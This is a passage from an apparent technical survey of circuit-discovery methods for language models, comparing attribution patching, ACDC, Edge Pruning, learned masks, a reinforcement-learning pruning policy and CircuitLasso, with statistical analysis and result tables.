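The second use was to correct the estimate of a head's average effect over a dataset by adding the head's average error from the calibration prompts. On factual completion, this reduced the error of the averages by 75 percent in Qwen3-8B and 79 percent in Qwen2.5-7B, compared with uncorrected attribution patching. It required no exact tests on the new prompts. Only 13 to 18 percent of the heads had calibration measurements, and the others kept their original estimates.

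The same correction made the averages for IOI in Qwen2.5-7B 52 percent less accurate. A correction helps only if it has the same sign as the true average error and is less than twice as large. A correction calibrated only on large estimates can fail this condition. Suppose a head's error is +0.4 on the quarter of prompts where its estimate is large, and −0.2 on the rest. Its true average error is −0.05, but its average error in the calibration data is +0.4, so subtracting 0.4 increases the absolute error from 0.05 to 0.45. The researchers think that this kind of selection bias explains the failure. On subject–verb agreement, they could not establish that the correction improved accuracy.

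They also tried learning from curvature instead of exact tests. They multiply each component's patch by +1 or −1 at random and use one Hessian-vector product to get a noisy curvature value for every component. In the earlier product example, the batched second-order correction wrongly added 3 to the estimate for *x*. With random signs, the interaction adds 3 half the time and subtracts 3 the other half, so it averages to zero.

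With 128 tests, learning from these values reduced the error on factual completion by 31 to 35 percent relative to verification alone, but it still did worse with 16 tests. The noise also grows with the number of components, because each one adds interactions. On IOI in Qwen3-8B, the typical ratio of noise to a head's own curvature rose from 5.8 with 32 heads to 77 with all 1,152.

### Stopping when the result is clear

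Adaptive testing also creates a statistical problem. An ordinary 95 percent confidence interval is valid if the researcher fixes the number of prompts in advance, but not if they check it after every prompt and stop as soon as it looks favourable, because each check is another chance to stop on a fluke. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) addresses this with confidence sequences, which are series of intervals that all contain the true value at once with a stated probability. The researcher can therefore check the interval at any time and stop whenever they choose.

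The simplest kind divides the permitted error probability among all possible stopping points. For scores between 0 and 1 and a total error probability *p*, the interval after *n* prompts extends on each side of the average by

*√(ln(2/pₙ) / 2n), with pₙ = 6p / (π²n²)*

The *pₙ* add up to *p*. With *p* = 0.05 and 2,000 prompts, the half-width is 0.070, compared with 0.030 for an interval at a fixed sample size.

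A second kind of interval adapts to how much the scores vary. It tests each candidate value of the true mean with an imaginary gambler, who starts with 1 unit of money and bets on whether the next score will be above or below that value. If the candidate is correct, the game is fair, and the gambler has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20 units. The interval therefore excludes every candidate for which the gambler has reached 20 units. When the scores are consistent, this happens quickly for wrong candidates, so the interval narrows fast.

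Asiaee tested IOI circuits of 3 to 13 heads in GPT-2 small by restoring their clean activations on corrupted prompts. The score was the share of the clean logit difference that returned, limited to between 0 and 1. After 2,000 prompts, the betting intervals had a half-width of about 0.005. With these intervals, Asiaee could establish after 102 to 118 prompts that the circuits recovered at least 90 percent of the difference. With the simpler intervals, this took almost 2,000 prompts or could not be established. A circuit that produces twice the clean logit difference also scores 1, so limiting the score hides this kind of error.

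Asiaee's method also lets a researcher concentrate on interventions that seem likely to fail. The researcher samples from a mixture of the original distribution and one that favors those interventions, then gives less weight in the average to interventions that the mixture draws more often than the original distribution would. Suppose the favored distribution makes up 30 percent of the mixture, and one intervention has a probability of 1 percent in the original distribution and 50 percent in the favored one. The researcher draws it with a probability of 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.157, so it gets a weight of 0.01/0.157, or 0.064. The researcher could use gradient scores to choose which interventions to favor.

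Focusing the sampling this way did not reduce the number of tests needed in a small image classifier. Showing that a simplified version of the network had a fidelity below 0.70 took a median of 88 tests over five runs with random sampling and 118 with sampling guided by past failures. Showing that another version had a fidelity of at least 0.90 took 1,217 tests with random sampling and 3,800 with guided sampling. Focused samples contain many interventions with small weights, which provide little information about the average over the original distribution.

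### Dropping weak candidates early

Testing many components and reporting the best one adds another bias, because chance partly determines which one scores highest. The simplest correction is to divide the error probability by the number of candidates, which widens the intervals surprisingly little. With the first kind of sequence and 2,000 prompts, the half-width is 0.070 for one component, 0.078 for GPT-2 small's 144 heads and 0.086 for its 32,491 edges. The main difficulty is the compute needed to run every edge on 2,000 prompts.

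One way to reduce the amount of testing is to drop a candidate once its interval lies entirely below those of the leaders. Asiaee calls this peeling, and it is a standard strategy for multi-armed bandits, which are problems of finding the best of several options by trying them. Suppose two heads have average effects of 0.30 and 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the simpler intervals, each would need about 930 prompts before the intervals separated. If the averages were 0.30 and 0.28, each would need about 143,000. Peeling avoids a lot of testing when most candidates are clearly weak, but it can't settle near-ties at the cutoff for inclusion in a circuit. Asiaee suggests using such bounds to drop weak candidates during circuit discovery, but tested them only on circuits chosen beforehand.

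Kramár and colleagues' gradient-free method similarly concentrates on the nodes with the largest effects so far. In each round, half of the compute goes to patching every remaining node on one more prompt pair, and half to testing the current top nodes on all the pairs. This method took more compute than attribution patching followed by verification, which suggests that starting from gradients is better than starting by treating all nodes equally. The result does not rule out a method that starts from the gradient ranking and then adapts.

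### When adaptive measurement paid

The number of prompts mattered most for methods that learned from earlier data. In analyses of 100 prompts, verification alone was better than learned selection in every setting. At 1,000 prompts, it was significantly better in 108 of 120 comparisons and significantly worse in none. Where learned selection did break even, it was projected to need between 900 and 24,000 prompts, depending on the task and budget. Corrections to dataset averages broke even sooner, after about 530 to 2,700 prompts. Hanna and colleagues' IOI dataset has 1,000 pairs, so a typical circuit study has too few prompts for most of these methods to break even.

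Single-prompt Guided-AP has no such delay, but its benefit depended on the accuracy required. On Gemma-2-9B, plain attribution patching was enough to keep the error within 2 percent on all three tasks. For a 1 percent target, Guided-AP took 2.1 seconds per layer on IOI, while verification alone needed 2,416 tests and took 16.4 seconds. On subject–verb agreement, verification reached the same target with 32 tests in 0.4 seconds, while Guided-AP took 1.3 seconds. On factual completion, Guided-AP missed the target, with an error of 1.2 percent.

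The best use of the budget also depends on where the errors are. When a few components account for most of the error, as they did among GPT-2's heads, testing those components exactly removes it. When the error is spread over thousands of neurons and mostly has one sign, a small random pilot helps more. Researchers can tell which case applies by checking whether the pilot's errors share a sign. For finding only the most important components from a few hundred prompts, none of these methods clearly improved on verifying components from the top of the ranking down and using the random-subset diagnostic to check for any that were missed.

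## Comparisons with search and learned masks

A gradient ranking scores every edge in the intact model, so it can't account for how removing one edge changes the importance of another. Search methods and learned masks change the circuit, measure the result and change it again. In most direct comparisons they find smaller faithful circuits than gradient rankings do, but they can take hundreds of times as long. Several of them use a gradient ranking to narrow the search or choose its starting point.

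### Deleting edges one at a time

ACDC, the method of Conmy and colleagues, starts with the whole model and works back from the output:

1. Take the component nearest the output that the search has not yet visited.
2. Choose one of its incoming edges, starting with those from the latest layers, and replace what it carries with the value from the corrupted prompt.
3. Run the current circuit and measure the KL divergence between its output and the full model's.
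4. If the divergence has risen by less than a threshold τ, delete the edge permanently. Otherwise, put it back.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the component's other incoming edges, then move to the next component.

A larger τ gives a smaller circuit. The threshold limits how much each deletion can raise the divergence but not the total increase, so 1,000 deletions with a τ of 0.001 could together raise it by almost 1. Bayat Makou and colleagues describe a stricter rule that compares the circuit's total divergence with τ, which directly limits the final circuit's error.

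On the Greater-Than task, ACDC kept 68 of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 edges. All 68 were in the circuit that researchers had found by hand, and they covered all five of its component types.

### Learning a mask

Edge Pruning, which Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, adjusts all the edges together. It leaves the model's weights alone and gives each edge a mask value *z* between 0 and 1. The input to a component *v* becomes

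*input to v = Σ [ z · (current output of u) + (1 − z) · (corrupted output of u) ]*

where the sum runs over all earlier components *u*, each with its own *z*. Gradient descent then adjusts the masks to reduce

*loss = KL divergence from the full model + λ₁(t − s) + λ₂(t − s)²*

Here *s* is the share of edges removed, and *t* is a target that rises during training. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ also change during training to keep *s* close to *t*. At the end, a cutoff such as 0.5 determines which edges stay.

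Rounding masks that settled around 0.5 would change the circuit. Edge Pruning therefore draws each *z* at random during training from a distribution that extends slightly beyond 0 and 1, then clips values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. As a result, many masks are exactly 0 or 1 before the final rounding. Each component also has its own mask that can switch off all its outgoing edges at once. Without these additional masks, Bhaskar and colleagues had difficulty reaching very small circuits.

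Edge Pruning uses gradients, as EAP does, but recomputes them as the circuit shrinks. In the earlier example of two redundant components, the metric was 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*), and both slopes were zero in the intact model. If training has lowered the mask on *b* to 0.5, the slope for *a* is 0.5, so lowering the mask on *a* would now reduce the metric. Training can therefore remove one component and keep the other.

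### Edge Pruning against EAP and ACDC

Bhaskar and colleagues compared the three methods on IOI prompts with 30 templates. They kept about 3.4 percent of GPT-2 small's edges in each circuit and measured the circuit's KL divergence from the full model on separate test prompts.

| Method | Prompts used to find the circuit | KL divergence | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 200 | 3.47 | 21 seconds |
| Edge Pruning | 200 | 0.25 | 46 minutes |
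| ACDC | 200 | 0.92 | 5.2 hours |
| EAP | 100,000 | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
| Edge Pruning | 100,000 | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

Choosing randomly between the two names gives a divergence of 0.69, and only Edge Pruning's circuit did better. It also matched the faithfulness of a larger ACDC circuit while keeping 1.2 percent of the model's edges, compared with ACDC's 3.2 percent.

With 100,000 prompts, Edge Pruning was faster than EAP and found a much more faithful circuit in under an hour. But EAP did no better with 100,000 prompts than with 200, so a researcher using it could stop at 200 and get a poor circuit in 21 seconds.

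The measure may favour Edge Pruning somewhat, since it trains on KL divergence, which plain EAP can't use. But Edge Pruning's circuits also scored best on each task's own metric, in all four tasks tested. On a single-template version of IOI and on choosing a gendered pronoun, its lead in faithfulness was small and appeared mainly in the smaller circuits. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that simple approximations are good enough when the prompts vary little. The comparison did not include EAP-IG, which is a stronger baseline than EAP on many tasks.

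The largest model tested was CodeLlama-13B, which has 3.87 million edges. The task was to evaluate expressions such as "(not False) and False". With written instructions in the prompt, a circuit of 1,041 edges was 79 percent accurate, compared with 82 percent for the full model. With worked examples instead of instructions, a circuit of 1,464 edges was 87 percent accurate, compared with 89 percent for the full model. A circuit made up of only the 653 edges that the two shared was 73 percent accurate on the prompts with instructions.

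This took 32 H100 GPUs. Much of the memory goes to storing each component's output separately, because every later component receives its own mixture of these outputs. The experiment shows that learned masks can find tiny circuits in a model of this size, but it did not test whether a gradient ranking could do the same with less compute.

### Adding noise instead of corrupted activations

Bian, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *IBCircuit*, learn a similar mask without corrupted prompts. They mix each component's activation *h* with random noise:

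*noisy activation = λ · h + (1 − λ) · noise*

The noise has the same mean and variance as the component's activations across a batch of prompts. As λ falls from 1 to 0, noise replaces more of the activation. Training minimises the KL divergence from the original model plus a penalty on how much information the noisy activations retain. The components or edges with the highest λ form the circuit.

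This saves researchers from designing corrupted prompts, but it can change which behaviour the circuit explains. As with mean ablation, the average of the noise preserves whatever the prompts in a batch have in common, such as the signal that a name should come next. Bian and colleagues report finding smaller and more faithful circuits than earlier methods did on IOI and Greater-Than.

Both kinds of mask did badly in a different test in *S³martCirc* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2027), which ablated the circuit itself instead of everything outside it and measured how much accuracy the model lost. On IOI in GPT-2, ablating the components chosen by exact patching lowered accuracy by 71 percent, and ablating those chosen by attribution patching lowered it by 13 percent. Ablating those chosen by a version of Edge Pruning adapted to select components instead of edges did not lower it. IBCircuit's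 selection did not contain a connected circuit.

A mask trained to preserve a behaviour with as few components as possible can leave redundant ones outside the circuit, and these may perform the behaviour when the circuit is ablated. A faithful circuit can therefore score low in this test. But the masks also recovered few components of the IOI circuit found by hand, so redundancy may not fully explain the low scores. Zheng and colleagues' method is also a learned mask, and ablating its circuits lowered accuracy by 96 percent. Those circuits contained 76 components on average, about twice as many as Edge Pruning's.

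### A policy that learns to prune

ACDC and Edge Pruning have to be run from scratch for each behaviour. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train one policy, a neural network that chooses the next action, to prune circuits for many behaviours. The training set had 12 behaviours, four variants each of IOI, Greater-Than and docstring completion.

For each behaviour, EAP-IG first selects 3,000 of GPT-2 small's edges. At each step, the policy can cut 1, 3, 10 or 30 of them, cut all the remaining edges out of one component, or stop. It then learns the new circuit's faithfulness, which Khadka defines as

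*f = 1 − (KL divergence of the circuit / KL divergence with every edge cut)*

The reward for each step is the change in

*w(1 − k/3,000) − λ · max(0, τ − f)*

where *k* is the number of edges left and τ is now a target for faithfulness. The first term rewards smaller circuits. The second is a heavy penalty that applies only when *f* drops below the target.

Khadka compared the policy with ACDC and with EAP-IG circuits built greedily. The table gives the number of edges each method needed for a faithfulness of at least 0.9. A dash means the method never reached 0.9.

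| Behaviour | ACDC | EAP-IG, logit difference | Policy | Forward passes for ACDC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 211 | 1,000 | 1,123 | 11,918 |
| Greater-Than | 84 | 100 | 464 | 4,383 |
| Docstring | 502 | 2,000 | – | 19,940 |
| Gendered pronoun | 67 | 100 | 390 | 4,155 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 163 | 700 | 440 | 6,590 |
| Acronyms | 103 | 100 | 445 | 3,401 |
| Simple syllogism | 108 | – | 290 | 7,682 |
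| Opposite syllogism | 155 | 2,000 | 700 | 9,782 |
| Country–capital | – | – | – | 5,171 |
| Multiple choice | 217 | 2,000 | 700 | 9,599 |

Khadka counts ACDC's circuits as the smallest on nine of the ten behaviours. By these figures they were smallest on eight, because EAP-IG needed three fewer edges on acronyms and no ACDC threshold reached 0.9 on country–capital. EAP-IG's sizes are all round numbers, so it may have needed somewhat fewer edges than the table shows. This would make little difference for the syllogisms or multiple choice, where ACDC's circuits were about a tenth the size of EAP-IG's or smaller.

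EAP-IG needed only about 100 edges on Greater-Than, gendered pronouns and acronyms, but on the simple syllogism even 3,000 edges fell just short of the 0.9 target. Scoring edges by KL divergence instead of logit difference brought country–capital up to the target with 3,000 edges, but docstring no longer reached it. A gradient ranking can therefore be nearly as good as a search on one task and need more than ten times as many edges on another.

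Some of what the policy learned carries over between behaviours, since it found circuits for seven new ones without further training. Their faithfulness was 0.997 on gendered pronouns and between 0.83 and 0.87 on the two syllogism tasks, country–capital and multiple choice. After another 80 rounds of training on each behaviour, faithfulness was between 0.89 and 0.995 across all seven. Policies trained from scratch for 200 rounds produced circuits 1.3 to 3.3 times as large.

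It also improved on the EAP-IG ranking it started from. On nine of the ten behaviours, its circuit was at least as faithful as the same number of top-ranked edges. Between 30 and 50 percent of the edges it kept ranked too low to be in that set, and removing these lower-ranked edges reduced faithfulness on nine of the ten behaviours.

Finding a circuit with the trained policy takes about 2,500 forward passes, but training the policy took about 600,000. All seven new behaviours in the comparison used additional training, which takes another 40,000 passes per behaviour, twice as many as ACDC's longest search in the table.

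Without it, the policy would use about 5,800 fewer passes per behaviour than ACDC does on average. These savings would offset the compute used in training after roughly 100 behaviours, although the circuits would usually be larger and less faithful. Khadka does not claim any saving in total compute.

### Running ACDC on the edges that EAP keeps

Researchers can use a ranking to discard most edges before starting a slower search. If EAP keeps 3,000 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges, ACDC has at most 3,000 left to test. Syed and colleagues tried this on the docstring task with many pairs of thresholds for the two methods. Running EAP and then ACDC recovered the known circuit better than EAP alone, so they recommend the combination.

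That is weak evidence for recommending the combination of EAP and ACDC in general. ACDC already did better than EAP on the docstring task, so the task favoured adding ACDC. The combination also has two thresholds to tune, and choosing the best pair from many trials will make it look better than fixing them in advance would.

The search also can't recover an edge the ranking has discarded. The first cut therefore has to keep many edges, and how many depends on the behaviour. Khadka left out induction, in which a model continues a repeated sequence, because EAP-IG had to keep about 16,000 edges before the set contained a faithful circuit.

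### Starting a mask from gradient scores

Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, used EAP-IG scores to set Edge Pruning's initial masks. They ranked edges by absolute score within each layer, converted the ranks into starting probabilities of keeping each edge, and trained the masks for 1,000 steps. Unlike removing low-scoring edges before training, this lets training bring back an edge that EAP-IG ranked too low.

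They also averaged edge scores across methods. One average combined EAP with two forms of EAP-IG, and another also included the trained masks. Because a mask has no sign, they first had to work out whether each edge helped or hurt the behaviour. Averaging worked better than taking each edge's highest or lowest score.

The table gives their results on the competition's private test set. Lower CMD and higher CPR are better, although CPR also increases when a circuit outperforms the model.

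| Method | Mean CMD | CPR, IOI in GPT-2 | CPR, IOI in Qwen-2.5 | CPR, colour questions in Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 1.89 | 1.73 | 1.15 |
| Edge Pruning started from EAP-IG | 0.04 | 2.37 | 1.71 | 1.16 |
| Average of three gradient methods | 0.04 | 2.11 | 1.88 | 0.79 |
| Average including the trained masks | 0.03 | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 |

Starting Edge Pruning from EAP-IG raised average CPR by 0.16, but nearly all of the gain came from IOI in GPT-2. Averaging the three gradient methods helped on IOI but hurt on the colour questions. Adding the trained masks to the average gave the highest or joint-highest CPR on all three tasks. None of the combinations had a lower mean CMD than EAP-IG, so they seem to be better at finding helpful edges but no more accurate in describing the model's normal behaviour.

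Mondorf and colleagues do not report Edge Pruning without the EAP-IG start, so their results can't show whether the gradient scores made training faster or better than the method's usual starting point would have.

### Choosing among several rankings

A much simpler search makes several rankings and keeps the one that gives the best circuit. Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, used this search to explain a model's answer to a single question. They wrote nine paraphrases of the question, ran EAP-IG on all ten versions, and built a circuit from each ranking. They tested the circuits on the original question and kept the most faithful one.

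The experiment on MMLU, a general knowledge test, used a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with 386,713 edges. Circuits of 5,000 edges reached an average faithfulness of about 0.6, on a scale that also penalises circuits for exceeding the model's score. EAP-IG on the original question alone needed 200,000 edges to reach that level. Averaging the ten rankings was no better than using the ranking from the original question, perhaps because averaging lowers the scores of edges that matter only for one wording.

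Some of the improvement must be luck, because Wu and Barez chose each circuit by its score on the same question they used to report its faithfulness. But a separate test suggests the better-scoring circuits contain more of the mechanism. On 32 prompts where GPT-2 small strongly preferred one gendered pronoun, they ablated gender-related features found in the best and worst of the ten circuits. The gap between the two pronouns' probabilities, initially 0.54, fell by 0.063 when they ablated features from the best circuits and by 0.011 when they ablated features from the worst.

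### How searches go wrong

ACDC never restores a deleted edge, so an early mistake affects every later decision. The order of the tests can matter even when two edges have the same effect and don't interact. Suppose the model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.8 and "John" 0.2, and corrupting either of two edges lowers the logit difference by 0.1. Corrupting whichever edge is tested first raises the KL divergence by 0.0008, so with a τ of 0.001, ACDC deletes it. Corrupting the other edge as well lowers the logit difference by another 0.1 but raises the divergence by a further 0.0025, so ACDC keeps that edge.

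KL divergence is nearly flat around its minimum, so ACDC's first deletions appear to have almost no effect. ACDC works backwards from the output, so it reaches edges into late components first, when the test for deletion is most lenient.

The same curve can make ACDC delete components that work against the right answer. Suppose the search has already deleted an edge that made "Mary" more likely. Deleting an edge that made "Mary" less likely now brings the output back towards the full model's, so the divergence falls and ACDC accepts the deletion at any threshold. This may partly explain why Conmy and colleagues recovered the IOI heads that work against the right answer only with very small thresholds. With logit difference as the metric, they did not recover these heads at all.

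Searching over whole sets of components avoids a fixed order of deletion. *Explaining the Explainer* (van Breda and Acar, 2026) applies this approach to a transformer that generates formulas to fit numerical data. The method repeatedly samples sets of attention heads and MLPs, scores each set by its size and performance, and shifts later samples towards the better sets. The paper reports smaller circuits than deleting components one at a time produced. Running one-at-a-time deletion afterwards rarely shrank the circuits further.

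This kind of search is hard to extend to edges because its sampling method, CMA-ES, keeps a matrix of how the choices for each pair of components vary together. For GPT-2 small's edges, that matrix would have about a billion entries.

Learned masks have no order of deletion, but they have many settings to choose. Mondorf and colleagues defined 17,496 possible combinations of learning rate, target size and other settings, and used an automatic search to try some of them. The best settings were different for each of the three model-task pairs, so a researcher with a new task would need compute to find good settings as well as to run the 1,000 training steps they used.

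ACDC has fewer settings, but its threshold needs tuning too. Khadka tried three thresholds for each behaviour, and Bayat Makou and colleagues needed a separate set of trials when they repeated their experiment on subject–verb agreement. Their additional work was justified on the copying task, where ACDC's circuits were far more accurate than EAP-IG's at the same size.

### Sparse features

Exact tests and learned masks are both impractical for edges between sparse autoencoder features. Two layers with 30,000 features each have 900 million possible edges between them. Testing each edge would take a separate run of the model, and learning a mask would mean training 900 million values through repeated forward and backward passes.

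Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, use regression instead. Their method, CircuitLasso, runs the model once on each prompt and stores the feature activations. It then predicts the features in a later layer, *Zⱼ*, from those in an earlier one, *Zᵢ*, by minimising

*‖Zⱼ − AᵀZᵢ‖² + λ‖A‖₁*

The matrix *A* has one weight for every possible edge. The second term penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values, which sets weak weights to exactly zero. If there is only one earlier feature, scaled so that its squared activations sum to 1, and λ is 0.4, a weight that would be 0.8 without the penalty becomes 0.6, and one that would be 0.1 becomes 0. The nonzero weights are the edges of the circuit.

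*A* still has 900 million weights in the example above. CircuitLasso saves time because fitting these weights requires no further runs of the model and is a convex problem, so training can't get stuck in a poor local solution.

Yin and colleagues tested CircuitLasso on heads and MLPs in 17 InterpBench models with known circuits. It made an average of 3.16 edge errors per circuit, compared with 2.98 for EAP-IG and 3.61 for EAP. CircuitLasso took 16 seconds per model, while EAP-IG took 49 and EAP took 34. Most of its errors were missing edges. A nonlinear version lowered the average to 2.84 errors but took 3.7 times as long.

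The researchers also used sparse features to reduce a classifier's reliance on gender when predicting people's professions from their biographies. In Gemma-2-9B, CircuitLasso found the relevant features in 107 seconds, compared with 908 seconds for a method that uses interventions. After they removed gender-related features and retrained the classifier, its accuracy was 96.9 percent with CircuitLasso and 96.0 percent with the slower method. This task needed features from only one layer, so it doesn't test whether CircuitLasso finds the right edges between layers.

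CircuitLasso never intervenes on the model, so an edge shows only that two features tend to vary together. In GPT-2 small, it linked a feature for hunger and thirst to one for words ending in "-self". Yin and colleagues call this link spurious and suggest that the two often appear in the same sentences. CircuitLasso's edges are best treated as candidates for causal tests, which can then cover far fewer connections. Yin and colleagues did not compare CircuitLasso with learned masks.

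### Matching the method to the task

| Situation | Method the results favour | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Graph of GPT-2 small's size, with a budget of only a few passes | EAP-IG | May need thousands of edges on some behaviours |
| Same graph, with thousands of passes available and a very small circuit required | ACDC | Depends on the threshold and the order of deletion |
| Varied prompts and under an hour of GPU time per training run | Edge Pruning | Tuning can require many training runs |
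| Millions of edges and many GPUs | Edge Pruning | No comparison with a gradient ranking at this size |
| Redundant components, with one working circuit required | ACDC or Edge Pruning | The circuit may leave out the backups |
| Redundant components, with all of them required | None of these methods by itself | Finding backups requires further tests after ablating the circuit |
| One prompt in a model with hundreds of thousands of edges | The best of several EAP-IG rankings | Selection on the same prompt overstates faithfulness |
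| A few dozen behaviours | A separate EAP-IG or ACDC run for each | The compute grows with every behaviour |
| Hundreds of behaviours | Possibly a trained policy such as MechRL's | Larger circuits, tested only on GPT-2 small |
| Edges between tens of thousands of sparse features | CircuitLasso, followed by causal tests | Its edges may reflect correlation alone |
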